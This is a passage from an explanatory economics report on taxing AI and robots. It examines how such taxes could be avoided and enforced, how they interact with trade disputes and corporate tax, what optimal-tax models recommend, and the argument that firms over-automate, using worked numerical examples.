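Etzioni, in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription*, argues that nobody could collect a token tax, because AI now runs on laptops, phones and servers in any country that declines to take part. How far he is right depends mostly on the rate, because avoiding a tax also costs money. If the insurer pays $100,000 a year for AI and running its own model would cost $120,000, it will pay a 3% tax, which adds only $3,000. At 115%, the rate needed to recover all of a worker's lost wage tax (see the previous section), it would pay $215,000 in total and have a strong reason to avoid the tax.

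**Buying AI from abroad.** A government can tax AI where the customer is instead of where the servers are, as Chicago does and as Irwin and colleagues propose. An American firm would then owe the same percentage on a Chinese company's service as on an American one, which addresses Etzioni's warning that a token tax makes Chinese models look cheaper. The tax is hard to collect, because a foreign seller may ignore the law, and the customer then has to declare the purchase. Auditors can find such payments in a company's accounts, but they will rarely check a household's.

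Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, told Roll Call that if the United States taxes AI, "it goes elsewhere". This is a good objection to a tax on training models, which a company can do almost anywhere. It is much weaker against a tax on customers, because moving a data centre to Canada does not move a customer such as an insurer.

A firm could avoid the tax by running a free open-weight model on its own computers, because it would have no AI bill to tax. Etzioni's objection is strongest here. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their own proposal and suggest that governments keep an international registry of advanced chips, to show which companies can run large models. Governments could also tax the chips when firms buy them, or require large users to report their own computing, following Virginia's rule for self-generated electricity. None of this would catch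 a small model on a laptop. Taxing those uses may not raise much money, but small models keep getting better, so this gap in the tax will probably grow.

**Hiding AI in other products.** An accounting package might include an AI assistant at no extra charge. Under Chicago's rule for such bundles, if the seller doesn't list the taxable part separately, the whole price is taxable unless the taxpayer proves that at least half of it pays for something else. A tax on AI alone could use the same rule, but sellers would soon keep the AI part just under half of the price. Chicago avoids most of this problem because it taxes nearly everything in the package anyway.

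**Changing the label.** Chicago ignores what a contract is called, so a "licence" is as taxable as a "lease". A narrower tax on AI would need a test of what counts as AI, and companies could make small design changes to fall outside it. Faivre and Cen suggest applying the tax when a firm advertises its product as AI. That would discourage exaggerated claims, and it might work at a low rate while the word AI helps to sell software, but at 115% companies would stop using the word.

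A seller could also avoid the tax by changing what it sells. Chicago's tax does not apply to services, such as writing a report for a customer. An AI company that sold finished claims letters instead of access to a model might argue that it, too, provides a service. Governments could close this gap by taxing the finished work of AI companies, but they would then have to distinguish letters written by a program from letters written by a person with a program's help.

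Chicago assumes that software is used at the main office of the person who holds the login. This works for an employee using a word processor, but not for a program that runs without an employee, because the program has no office. An insurer could book the program's work to a subsidiary in another state, and the city would then have to show from the company's records that Chicago customers or staff benefited from it.

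Employers might also respond to a robot tax by moving production abroad and shipping the goods back, as Cowen pointed out. To prevent this, a government could tax imported cars on the robot work that went into them. The EU does something similar for the carbon dioxide emitted in making imported steel and cement, but foreign factories can report those emissions in tonnes, and there is no agreed unit for robot work.

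Firms' threats to leave are not always serious. According to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*, the technology industry had long protected its Virginia tax breaks by threatening to move. The state's Senate Democrats judged that the threat had become less convincing as other states considered restrictions on data centres. The tax is also low and lasts only two years, so it gives firms little reason to abandon a building that cost billions.

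### Trade disputes and tax treaties

Countries outside the United States also risk American retaliation, because most of the AI companies they would tax are American. Several European countries already have a digital services tax, which takes a few per cent of the revenue that large technology companies earn from local users. Irwin and colleagues say that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to drop these taxes. In June 2026 Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned new ones, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that in July he announced an investigation into the EU's treatment of American technology companies.

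A token tax in Europe would probably provoke the same response. A country that buys $2 billion of American AI a year would collect $60 million from a 3% tax, but could put billions of dollars of exports at risk. Irwin and colleagues recommend that countries act together, and they cite the EU's privacy and AI laws, which took effect despite American opposition. The comparison makes a joint tax look easier to pass than it is, because EU tax laws need the agreement of every member state and those laws did not.

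World trade rules are less of a barrier to a tax on AI sales than American policy is. The rules generally require countries to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones in the service sectors they have opened to trade, and a tax on all AI sales meets that requirement. Disputes arise when the tax applies only to companies above a certain size and every local company happens to be smaller.

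Most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed base there, such as an office. This rule could apply to a tax on the imputed income of a foreign company's software, but it normally does not apply to taxes on sales or electricity.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a study of Britain, describes a future in which British firms pay licence fees to foreign AI companies and deduct them from their taxable profits, while competition shrinks the profits that remain. A robot tax would then raise some money from the machines but none from the AI companies' unusually high profits. The study favours a levy on AI revenue or a withholding tax, under which the British customer would keep back part of the fee and send it to the tax office. Britain's treaty with the United States generally rules out withholding tax on royalties, so the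 withholding tax would need a new treaty if AI fees count as royalties.

### Overlap with corporate tax

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows that taxing robots and raising corporate tax affect a firm's decisions differently, although the journalist Izabella Kaminska, whose argument Bruegel also summarises, saw little difference between them, as did Marwala. If a firm earns $100 with workers and $120 with machines, a 21% tax on profits leaves it $79 or $94.80, so it still chooses the machines. A $25 charge on the machines reduces the $120 to $95, so the firm keeps its workers.

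A firm could normally deduct a token tax before calculating its corporate tax, so collecting both is not quite double taxation. A profitable AI company that paid $3,000 in token tax would owe $630 less in corporate tax.

Double taxation occurs when the same computing is taxed at several stages. Chicago exempts a company that resells computing unchanged, but not one that builds a product on it. If a software developer spends $100 on cloud servers and sells its product for $300, the city collects $15 on the servers and $45 on the product. A larger rival that owns its servers owes only the $45. A value-added tax avoids this by refunding the tax businesses pay on their purchases, but doing the same for a tax on computing would also remove the tax from every firm that replaced its staff with AI.

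### Whether the tax is only theoretical

No country appears to have levied the tax Gates described in 2017, with a rate based on the taxes of the worker replaced. O'Mahoney's bill and Dallinger's levy never became law, and the South Korean measure often called the first robot tax changed a tax credit for investment in automation. Italy perhaps came closest to Dallinger's idea in 1998, when it replaced employers' health contributions and some other taxes with a regional tax on business value added. It has since let firms deduct the cost of permanent staff, which favours workers over machines more than Dallinger's levy would have.

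Gates has left the details open. In 2017 he told Quartz that people should start discussing how to measure the tax, and TechRepublic's *Bill Gates Says Some Jobs Should Be Off-Limits to AI* notes that his 2026 essay gives no detailed rate. He was more specific in an autumn interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. According to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026), he proposed to "define a unit of labour" and charge the same payroll tax on it whether a person or a robot did the work. He did not say what the unit would be. On the $50,000 job, the tax would be $7,650, a third less than if income tax were included.

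Faivre and Cen write that the debate has moved from a "largely theoretical" one about robot taxes to concrete proposals. Chicago and Virginia show that this is true of AI taxes in general, but it is not yet true of a tax on machines' work that matches the tax on workers. Critics who call such a tax theoretical often combine three complaints that apply to different designs: that no law could define what is taxed, that no one could measure how much each firm owes, and that firms would not pay.

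| Design | Can a law define it? | Can officials measure it? | Can they enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly charge on equivalent human work | Not for most software | Only by estimate | Poorly, since firms hold the evidence |
| Charge for each dismissal due to AI | Roughly | Dismissals yes, causes no | Poorly, since firms can give another reason |
| Charge per hour on named machines | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the work moves abroad |
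| Percentage of AI sales | Roughly | Yes | At low rates, except for AI that firms run themselves |
| Tax on all cloud computing | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Tax on data-centre electricity | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the data centre moves |

Most designs that avoid all three complaints do so by ignoring whether a machine replaced anyone. Taxes on specific types of machine are a partial exception, and robotaxis are the best case. Regulators already license self-driving cars, operators record every mile, and a company can't serve Phoenix with taxis based somewhere else. It is also clear which human job the machine does. If a driver earning $50,000 covers 50,000 miles a year, a charge of 23 cents a mile would match the income and payroll tax on the driver's wage.

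## Why standard tax theory leaves machines untaxed, and the exceptions

Even where a government could measure and tax a machine's work, as it could with robotaxis, many economists would advise against it, mainly because of a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. They proved that a government should preserve production efficiency even if it can raise money only through taxes that discourage people from working and spending. An economy has production efficiency when it cannot raise its output by using the same inputs differently. The government can tax what households earn and buy, but it should not tax intermediate goods, the goods that firms sell to each other, such as steel and factory robots.

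### The theorem with two firms

A robot maker needs 500 hours of work to build a robot, and the robot saves a carmaker 600 hours over its life. Work costs both firms $20 an hour, so the robot sells for $10,000 and saves the carmaker $12,000. A 25% tax on robots raises the price to $12,500, so the carmaker hires people instead. The government collects nothing, and the same cars take 600 hours of work instead of 500, which wastes 100 hours, worth $2,000, for every robot the carmaker doesn't buy.

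A better robot that saves 700 hours would still be worth buying, and the government would collect $2,500 in tax on it. The carmaker would recover that money through the price of its cars, so the government could raise the same sum by taxing cars instead, and the carmaker would still buy the other robot.

Diamond and Mirrlees showed that a government can always improve on a tax like this. It can abolish the robot tax and adjust its other taxes to keep take-home pay and shop prices the same, so households have no reason to work or spend differently. The carmaker then uses robots, and each robot frees 100 hours that people can spend making $2,000 worth of other things. The government can give these to whomever it likes, so somebody gains and nobody loses. This change would improve any tax system that includes a robot tax, so the best tax system cannot include one.

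The proof needs four conditions:

- The government can set a separate tax rate for every good and every kind of work. Abolishing the robot tax might cut car workers' pay from $20 an hour to $18 and raise robot engineers' pay from $40 to $42. To keep take-home pay the same, the government would have to subsidise car workers by $2 an hour and tax engineers by $2.
- Nobody keeps an untaxed profit above the normal return on investment, because competition removes it or the government taxes it away. Otherwise abolishing the robot tax would change shareholders' incomes in a way the government couldn't offset.
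- Firms are too small to set prices, and prices reflect everything their decisions do to other people.
- The government has some way to hand out the extra output, such as an equal payment to everyone.

No real economy fully meets the first three conditions. The profit condition matters if a few AI companies earn enormous profits, though that is mainly an argument for taxing profits well. The condition on prices fails in models where firms automate too much. The models of redistribution below all concern the condition on separate tax rates.

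The theorem also casts doubt on part of the tax-bias argument. In an earlier example, a worker on $20 an hour cost the firm $21.53, and a $21 machine replaced the worker only because of payroll tax. But if other employers also pay $21.53 for an hour of such work, they must get at least that much output from it. When the worker moves to another firm, the economy therefore gains at least $21.53 of output, while the machine costs only $21. On this view, payroll tax does its harm by discouraging people from working, and the remedy is to change the tax on wages, not to tax the machine. This reasoning fails if the worker doesn't find another job.

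### Summers's objection

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, made the argument within weeks of Gates's 2017 interview in a Financial Times column, *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical*. He imagined that 50 people could build robots to do the work of 100, and argued that a high enough robot tax would stop anyone from building them. He thought it better to enjoy the extra output and protect the displaced workers with taxes and transfers. Like Varoufakis, he objected to singling out robots, since other innovations also reduce the work available, such as vaccines in medicine.

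Summers's conclusion depends on the government paying the displaced workers. If it doesn't, the robots make the country richer and those workers poorer. That alone is not a strong case for a robot tax, since a Congress that refuses to raise taxes on the winners may well refuse to tax robots too. The harder problem for Summers is that even if Congress is willing, the tax office has to work out whom to pay.

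### Why income tax may not be enough

The tax office sees what people earn, but not how hard they worked or what else they could have earned. An assembler on $20 an hour makes $40,000 in 2,000 hours. An engineer on $50 an hour can make $40,000 in 800 hours. If the government offers a generous benefit to people who earn $40,000, some engineers will cut their hours and claim it, so the government has to keep the benefit small. A law could instead give assemblers a lower tax rate, but firms would soon relabel other staff as assemblers.

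A robot tax raises the demand for assemblers and lowers the demand for the engineers who design automated lines. If the assembler's hourly wage moves to $21 and the engineer's to $49, the assembler earns $42,000 in 2,000 hours, and the engineer has to work 857 hours to match it. Imitating the assembler becomes less attractive, so the government can pay assemblers a little more without leading engineers to imitate them. This effect doesn't depend on how much money the robot tax raises.

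The exception depends on workers not being perfect substitutes for one another. As Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro explain in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2017), Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that production efficiency is still optimal under a single income tax schedule if all workers are perfect substitutes. If an engineer did the work of two and a half assemblers, the engineer's wage would always be two and a half times an assembler's, and no robot tax could change that ratio. Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that efficiency may not be optimal when people do different kinds of work, because a tax on production can then change their relative wages.

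The tax still makes the carmaker use more labor than it needs, but at a low rate this costs very little. A 1% tax deters firms from buying only those robots that would have saved them less than 1% of the price, so the average loss is about half a percent. A 10% tax deters roughly ten times as many purchases, with ten times the average loss on each, so it costs about a hundred times as much. The effect on wages is only about ten times as large. This is why the best robot tax in these models tends to be above zero but low.

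### Robots that replace routine workers

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro divide workers into routine ones, whose tasks machines can take over, and non-routine ones, whom machines make more productive. They call any input that has both effects a robot, so the term includes much office software. Their simplest model is a task model in which non-routine workers receive a fixed share of output. Robots and routine workers cost the same at the borderline task, so a 5% robot tax can raise the routine wage by at most 5%. The tax also reduces output slightly, and non-routine pay falls with it. It helps only while routine workers still do some of the tasks, because there is no routine wage to raise once robots do them all.

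The paper's main model follows several generations of American workers, decade by decade, as robots get cheaper. People choose a routine or non-routine occupation before they start work and cannot change it later. Under the current tax system, inequality rises enormously and routine workers end up worse off. The best policy includes a robot tax of 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the decade from 2028, 0.6% in the decade from 2038 and nothing after that. An August 2020 draft had 7%, 3% and 1%, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

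The robot tax ends because it helps only people who can no longer switch occupations. When the government supports a 55-year-old assembler, it has to worry only that engineers will work fewer hours to claim the same benefit, and a robot tax makes that less attractive. With an 18-year-old, the worry is that generous treatment of assemblers will discourage people from training as engineers. A robot tax doesn't solve that problem, so the government does better to leave robots untaxed and treat future routine workers less generously.

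A government would find it hard to keep to this plan. By 2048 a new group of older routine workers would be unable to retrain, and taxing robots would help them too. But young people who expected the tax to return would have less reason to learn non-routine work. Rebelo and colleagues assume that the government can commit itself permanently, which few parliaments can do.

Even the highest of these rates is far below what Gates described in 2017. On the robot that costs $30,000 a year, a 5.1% tax comes to $1,530, while matching the tax on a $50,000 wage would take $11,470, or 38% of the robot's cost. The economists also reject Gates's reason for the tax, because automation in their model raises total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. That result is partly due to how they set up the model. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*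 that models of this kind leave out public services that become more expensive as wages rise.

Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2018) models three occupations. Robots replace routine workers, who are often in the middle of the pay scale, but not low-paid manual workers such as cleaners or high-paid cognitive workers such as managers. Taxing robots therefore narrows the pay gap between an assembler and a manager but widens the gap between an assembler and a cleaner, so in theory the best policy could be a tax or a subsidy. Using US data, Thuemmel finds an optimal tax of 1.8% if people cannot change occupation and 0.86% if they can. The welfare gain is small, and both the tax and the gain become negligible as robots get cheaper, even though inequality rises.

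Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, economists at MIT, derived formulas for the optimal tax that don't require choosing a list of occupations. The formulas depend on a few measurable quantities, such as how much robots change wages at each level of pay, so the result depends less on how the economist models the labour market. Using published estimates of these quantities, they found an optimal tax between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. The estimates come from factory robots, however, so we can infer little from them about the best tax on a program that drafts insurance letters. They also found conditions under which the best tax falls as automation advances.

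Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici reached a very different result in 2014. They compared equipment, which replaces low-skilled workers and makes high-skilled ones more productive, with buildings, which favour neither. In their model, the best tax rate on returns from equipment is 27 percentage points higher than on returns from buildings at first, and 40 points higher in the long run. If buildings were untaxed, the long-run rate on equipment would be 40%, which would add about $2,700, or 14%, to the $19,000 that the $100,000 machine described earlier has to earn each year. That increase is less than half of what matching the tax on a wage would require, but the extra tax on equipment is permanent and rises over time.

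The results differ mainly because workers in the 2014 model cannot learn new skills. When Rebelo and colleagues added the choice of occupation and falling robot prices, the case for a permanent tax disappeared.

### AI that replaces cognitive workers

All these models assume that machines take work from the people a government would want to help, but AI may instead take work from people who need less help. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) adapts the 2014 model to a country with manual and cognitive workers and two kinds of capital. Traditional capital, such as machines and assembly lines, raises cognitive pay relative to manual pay, while AI lowers it.

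At first, cognitive workers earn more, and the government limits what it gives manual workers so that cognitive workers will not work less and claim the same support. The best tax on each kind of capital follows a simple rule:

tax = −(strength of the limit) × (change in manual pay relative to cognitive pay when firms use more of that capital) × (a positive number)

More traditional capital lowers manual pay relative to cognitive pay, so the government should tax that capital, whereas more AI raises manual pay relative to cognitive pay, so the government should subsidise AI. For example, subsidising a chatbot that lowers lawyers' pay makes it easier for the government to help roofers.

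The signs of the taxes change if AI lowers cognitive pay far enough. The government then wants to support cognitive workers, but it can only be so generous because manual workers might claim the same support. It should therefore tax AI and subsidise both traditional capital and manual work. In between, if neither group would gain by imitating the other, the rule gives a tax of zero on both kinds of capital. Paying everyone a basic income changes none of these signs.

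Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. This description is loose, since workers in the model can't change type. In the equations, the turning point comes when manual workers have a reason to imitate cognitive ones, which would normally mean that manual work pays better. American professionals still earn more on average than manual workers, so the model probably supports a subsidy today, although the economists think the turning point could come soon. They give no rates for the subsidy or the tax.

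Gates wants to tax both robots and tokens, but if factory robots count as traditional capital, the two taxes should never both be positive under this model. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) similarly treats computers and robots as capital and AI software as something separate. A tax on chips and a tax on tokens may therefore affect wages differently, even though both raise the price of AI.

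Korinek and Lockwood consider a more distant exception in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). Under the 1971 theorem, robots go untaxed because they are intermediate goods, which matter only for what they help produce for people. If autonomous AI systems used a growing share of resources for their own purposes, taxes on human consumption would miss much of the economy. They compare taxing such systems to harvesting a stock that grows, like fish in a lake. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value the future.

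### When the government can pay displaced workers

In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026), Ryota Nakatani of the International Monetary Fund and Hiroaki Miyamoto of Hitotsubashi University compare taxes on capital income, unskilled wages, robots and consumption. Their model of the US economy has skilled workers, unskilled workers and capitalists, who own everything and save. Robots and AI replace unskilled workers. After robots become more productive, the economists vary each tax separately to find the rate that gives the highest welfare in the long run.

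In the paper's model, the best robot tax is zero. A robot loses 15% of its value a year, and its owner wants a return of about 6%, so it has to earn about 21% of its price each year. An annual tax of 1% of its value therefore makes it almost 5% more expensive to use. Capitalists respond by owning fewer robots, and over the long run the lost output cancels most of what unskilled workers gain. An earlier version of the paper also recommended no robot tax, but it called for cutting the consumption tax, while the July version calls for raising it.

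Two features of the model make a robot tax look worse than it does elsewhere. First, the government can send extra revenue directly to unskilled workers and tax their wages at a separate rate, so it hardly needs a robot tax to help them. These conditions are close to those of the 1971 theorem. Second, the economists measure welfare by adding up each person's percentage gain, so a 1% gain for a capitalist counts as much as a 1% gain for an unskilled worker. By that measure, the best policy can leave displaced workers worse off than they would otherwise be.

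Nakatani and Miyamoto assume that if robots become 1% cheaper relative to unskilled labour, firms raise their ratio of robots to unskilled workers by 1.9%. They think the best robot tax stays around zero unless machines become much closer substitutes for people. AI is improving quickly, so this exception may matter more than the near-zero result.

The choice of tax also depends on who decides. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024) find that workers with a majority of the votes would, in the long run, tax capital more heavily than labour and use the money for a partial basic income. This tax would fall on capital in general, not just on the machines that replace people.

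The most recent theory concerns income tax itself. Kleven and Zidar (2026), in *Automation and Optimal Taxation*, use the task model and, according to Bastani and colleagues, show that automation calls for more progressive taxes on labour, meaning rates that rise more steeply with pay. Summers would presumably approve, since this redistributes through wage taxes. But Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, warns that overly progressive taxes can weaken the incentive to work and slow growth. Rebelo and colleagues found that adding a robot tax and higher income tax rates to the current US system reduces inequality but also substantially reduces output, while redesigning the income tax from scratch would reduce output less but be difficult to put into practice.

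### Why the models disagree

| Model | Workers whom machines replace | Can workers change jobs? | Can the government pay them directly? | Best tax on machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and Mirrlees | Any | Either way | Yes | Zero |
| Rebelo and colleagues | Routine | Only before they start work | No | 5.1%, 2.2% and 0.6% of the price by decade, then zero |
| Thuemmel, fixed occupations | Routine | No | No | 1.8% |
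| Thuemmel, free choice | Routine | Yes | No | 0.86% |
| Costinot and Werning | Those whose wages fell in the data | As reflected in the data | No | 1% to 3.7% of the value |
| Slavík and Yazici | Low-skilled | No | No | On the return, 27 to 40 points above buildings |
| Growiec and colleagues | Cognitive | No | No | Subsidy for AI at first, tax later |
| Nakatani and Miyamoto | Unskilled | No | Yes | Zero |

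The size and duration of the tax depend most on whether a model assumes that workers can move to jobs that machines don't threaten. Thuemmel's two results are the clearest evidence, because he changes only this assumption and the rate falls by half. In Rebelo and colleagues' model, the tax ends once all the workers who cannot switch jobs have retired. In Slavík and Yazici's, workers can never switch and the tax is permanent. Nakatani and Miyamoto's workers cannot switch either, but the government in their model can help them without a robot tax. Whether to tax or subsidise a machine depends instead on whose wages it pushes down, as the model of AI shows.

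Rebelo and colleagues cite some evidence that older generations barely changed occupation when relative wages shifted, while new generations responded strongly. This supports a temporary tax on machines that take over routine work, because a young person in the 1990s could see assembly jobs disappearing and train for something else.

AI makes it much harder to know what to train for. Programming looked like a safe, non-routine choice a few years ago, and employment has since fallen among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. If students cannot tell which skills will keep their value, each new generation may be in the same position as the older assemblers in the model, and the case for a small tax would still hold after 2048.

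## The argument that firms replace too many workers

The models of redistribution assume that automation makes a country richer, and they use a small tax to share the gains. Other economists argue that firms automate more than is good for the economy, either because taxes distort their decisions or because they ignore the costs to other people. If so, a machine labour tax would correct this excess, and even people who do not care how income is shared would have a reason to support it.

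### Automation that saves almost nothing

Acemoglu and colleagues put the gap between the taxes on labour and capital into a task model. If an hour of work costs a firm $20, the worker receives $14.90 after tax at 25.5%. The economists also assume that jobs are scarcer than they should be, for example because bargaining keeps wages up, and that the worker would have accepted 15% less, or about $12.70.

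Then a machine becomes available that does the task for $19.90 an hour. The firm buys it and saves 10 cents an hour. If the worker finds no other job, the government loses $5.10 in tax and the worker loses about $2.20, so the economy is about $7.20 an hour worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so automation", because it displaces a worker but barely makes production cheaper. A machine that did the task for $10 an hour would save more than the government and the worker lose together, so it would benefit the economy even if the worker never found another job.

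As in the payroll tax example in the previous section, the loss arises only if the worker doesn't find another job. In this model, automation reduces the demand for labour, so some people stop working.

### The best tax rates and the second choice

The economists' formula for the best tax on labour or capital has three parts:

tax ÷ (1 − tax) = cost of raising revenue ÷ responsiveness − correction for scarce jobs

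The claim that the United States taxes work too heavily depends on jobs being scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people work 0.7% more, or save 0.65% more, when they keep 1% more of what they earn from doing so. Their results imply a cost of raising revenue of 0.2362. Dividing this by 0.65 gives a capital tax equal to 0.3634 of what is left after tax, which is a rate of 26.65%. For labour, dividing by 0.7 and subtracting a correction of 0.1146 for job scarcity gives 0.2228, which is a rate of 18.22%. Without the correction, the labour tax would be about 25%, almost the same as today's.

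At these rates, the prices of workers and machines reflect what each costs the economy, so in the model there is no reason to tax automation as well. An automation tax is useful only if Congress will not or cannot adopt these rates. It is an extra tax only on machines that do tasks in which people still have an advantage. With an automation tax of 10.15%, a firm would automate a task only if the machine cut its cost by more than 10.15%. To replace the worker who costs $21.53 an hour, a machine would have to cost less than about $19.34. The firm would therefore keep the worker if the alternative were the $21 machine, but would still replace the worker with the $10 machine.

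| Policy | Tax on labour | Tax on capital | Automation tax | Change in employment | Change in net output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax system of the 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | None | – | – |
| Best rates | 18.22% | 26.65% | None | +4.02% | +0.44% |
| Automation tax alone | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% | −0.10% |
| Automation tax with a new capital tax | 25.5% | 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% | +0.16% |
| Automation tax with a lower labour tax | 24.89% | 10% | 13.07% | +1.96% | +0.20% |

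The automation tax alone achieves a little over a quarter of the gain in jobs. When the economists also let the capital tax change, the capital tax goes down, although its best rate without constraints is far higher. Once the automation tax keeps firms from buying so-so machines, cheaper capital mostly goes into tasks that machines already do well, which makes the remaining workers more productive.

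The model also estimates how much revenue the government loses for each job a tax change creates. The cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost $162,851 per job. A cut in labour taxes with the same total cost would have created more than three times as many jobs, at $45,954 each. Combining lower capital taxes with an automation tax would have cost $67,316 per job, and moving to the best tax rates only $32,378. These figures are the model's predictions, but their order supports cutting payroll tax before taxing machines.

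### How firm the numbers are

The best tax rates depend heavily on how strongly saving responds to its return. Acemoglu and colleagues took their figure of 0.65 for this response from studies of wealth taxes in small European economies. In *Comments on “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, Zwick (2020) calls this choice non-standard and points to estimates between 6 and 14 from the first round of immediate write-offs in the United States. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that studies of tax breaks for investment measure how much firms want to buy, not how much people save in the long run.

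By their own test, a tax system that taxes capital at 10% favours machines as long as the figure is below about 2.8. The limit rises to about 5.9 at the 5% rate that followed the 2017 law, and to about 9 at the 3.3% estimated for equipment in 2025. The rates in the model are out of date, but updating them strengthens the case. Katz suspects the figure could be above 1 because capital moves easily between countries, which would still leave a bias. Zwick's range would remove most or all of the bias.

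The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a draft that Acemoglu and colleagues presented in March 2020, the best tax rates were 9% on labour and 22% on capital, and adopting them raised employment by 6.5%. In the published paper, the best labour rate was double that and the gain in employment was 4.02%. Zwick objects that the model has frictions in the labour market but none in the capital market. When Acemoglu and colleagues added an equal friction for capital, the gains fell by about half.

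The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* disputes the premise that robots reduce the demand for labour without raising productivity, citing data from 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. But robots can raise productivity a good deal on average even if the last one a firm buys barely pays for itself, and the model's argument concerns only that last robot.

AI is a harder problem for the model, which assumes that cost alone determines how far firms automate. If firms are instead waiting for a machine that can do the task at all, they may save a great deal once it arrives. Acemoglu and colleagues accept in a footnote that their argument for restraining automation can then fail. The argument fits a self-checkout till better than an AI model that drafts a contract for a few dollars.

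They also mention an error that firms would make even under a perfect tax system. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour in a job with strong bargaining power and could earn $20 elsewhere. A firm that replaces the worker with a machine costing $25 an hour saves $5, but the economy spends $25 to free someone whose work is worth $20. Firms have the most reason to automate jobs that pay best for the skills involved, and some of what they save is a transfer from the worker.

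### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University, describes a mistake that comes from competition. Workers are also customers. When a firm lays people off, they spend less, and its competitors lose sales too. The model uses these symbols:

- *N* is the number of competing firms, which are all alike.
- *s* is what a firm saves on each task it automates, the wage minus the price of the AI.
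- *l* is the spending that the whole industry loses for each automated task. It equals the wage, times the share of lost pay that workers don't recover, times the share of income they spend on the industry's products.
- *k* measures how quickly it gets harder to fit AI into the firm's work.
- *t* is a tax on each automated task.

Suppose a firm has automated a share *a* of its tasks. Automating one more saves *s*, but costs *k* × *a* to set up and *t* in tax. The industry also loses *l* in sales, and because the firms divide sales equally, this firm bears only *l*/*N* of it. It stops automating when the saving equals the costs:

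s = k × a + t + l/N, so a = (s − t − l/N) ÷ k

If one owner controlled every firm, that owner would bear the whole loss *l* and would automate only (s − l) ÷ k of the tasks. For competing firms to choose the same share, the tax has to charge each one for the loss it causes to the others:

t = l × (1 − 1/N)

For example, suppose the wage is $50,000 a year and the other amounts are shares of it. The AI costs half the wage, so *s* is 0.5. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover a fifth of their lost pay, so *l* is 0.4. With five firms and *k* equal to 1, each firm automates 0.5 − 0.08, or 42% of its tasks. The best share for the industry is 10%. The tax that corrects this is 0.32 of the wage, or $16,000 a year per automated job, about 40% more than the $11,470 in wage taxes that the worker and employer paid.

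At 42%, the firms are $2,310 a year worse off for each original job than if nobody had automated. At 10%, they would be $250 better off, provided the government returned the tax money to them. But a firm that refused to automate while the other four did would lose $6,720, because its sales would shrink and it would save nothing.

A voluntary agreement would not last, since any member would gain by breaking it. Even if four of the five firms kept to the agreement, they would still automate 18% of their tasks. If firms had to give workers all their profits, automation would fall only to 37%. A basic income raises every firm's sales by the same amount whatever the firm does, so it does not change the decision to automate.

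### Whether the lost spending comes back

The result depends on how much of their pay displaced workers recover, and the example uses a pessimistic assumption. In their own illustration, Falk and Tsoukalas assume that workers recover 30%. They cite evidence that displaced workers have large and lasting losses, but in the research that Acemoglu and colleagues use, the estimated permanent loss is 5% to 25% of earnings. The table changes one assumption at a time.

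| Assumption | Automation without a tax | Best share | Correcting tax on a $50,000 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 42% | 10% | $16,000 |
| Workers recover 85% of lost pay | 48.5% | 42.5% | $3,000 |
| Workers recover all of it | 50% | 50% | None |
| Workers find jobs that pay 20% more | 52% | 60% | A subsidy of $4,000 |
| Workers spend 5% of income on the industry's products | 49.2% | 46% | $1,600 |
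| Fifty firms compete | 49.2% | 10% | $19,600 |

With an 85% recovery, the argument still supports a tax, but one that is four-fifths smaller. If AI leads workers to better jobs, firms automate too little. But past recoveries may be a poor guide if many occupations lose work together, because displaced people cannot all move into each other's jobs. In the interview reprinted by the World Economic Forum (2017), Gates said that machines would become able to replace people in several kinds of work at about the same time, and gave warehouses and driving as examples.

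Lower prices could also bring back demand. Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago and former governor of India's central bank, expects that firms automating to raise productivity will cut their prices, sell more and hire more. *The AI Layoff Trap* assumes that people spend a fixed share of their income on an industry's products whatever the price, so a lower price lets them buy more but never raises the industry's revenue. This assumption is too pessimistic for translation if lower prices attract enough new customers to raise total spending, and too optimistic for table salt, because people don't buy more salt when it gets cheaper and so spend less on it. Falk and Tsoukalas also measure losses in money, and they acknowledge that this understates what customers gain when better AI lowers prices.

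The owners of firms spend some of their extra profit too. If they spent 30% of it on the industry's products, automation in the example would fall only from 42% to 39%. If they spent 90%, it would fall to 21%, still twice the best share. But the model leaves out what the AI company does with its income. On the $50,000 job, the firm pays $25,000 a year for AI, and that money goes to people who also buy things.

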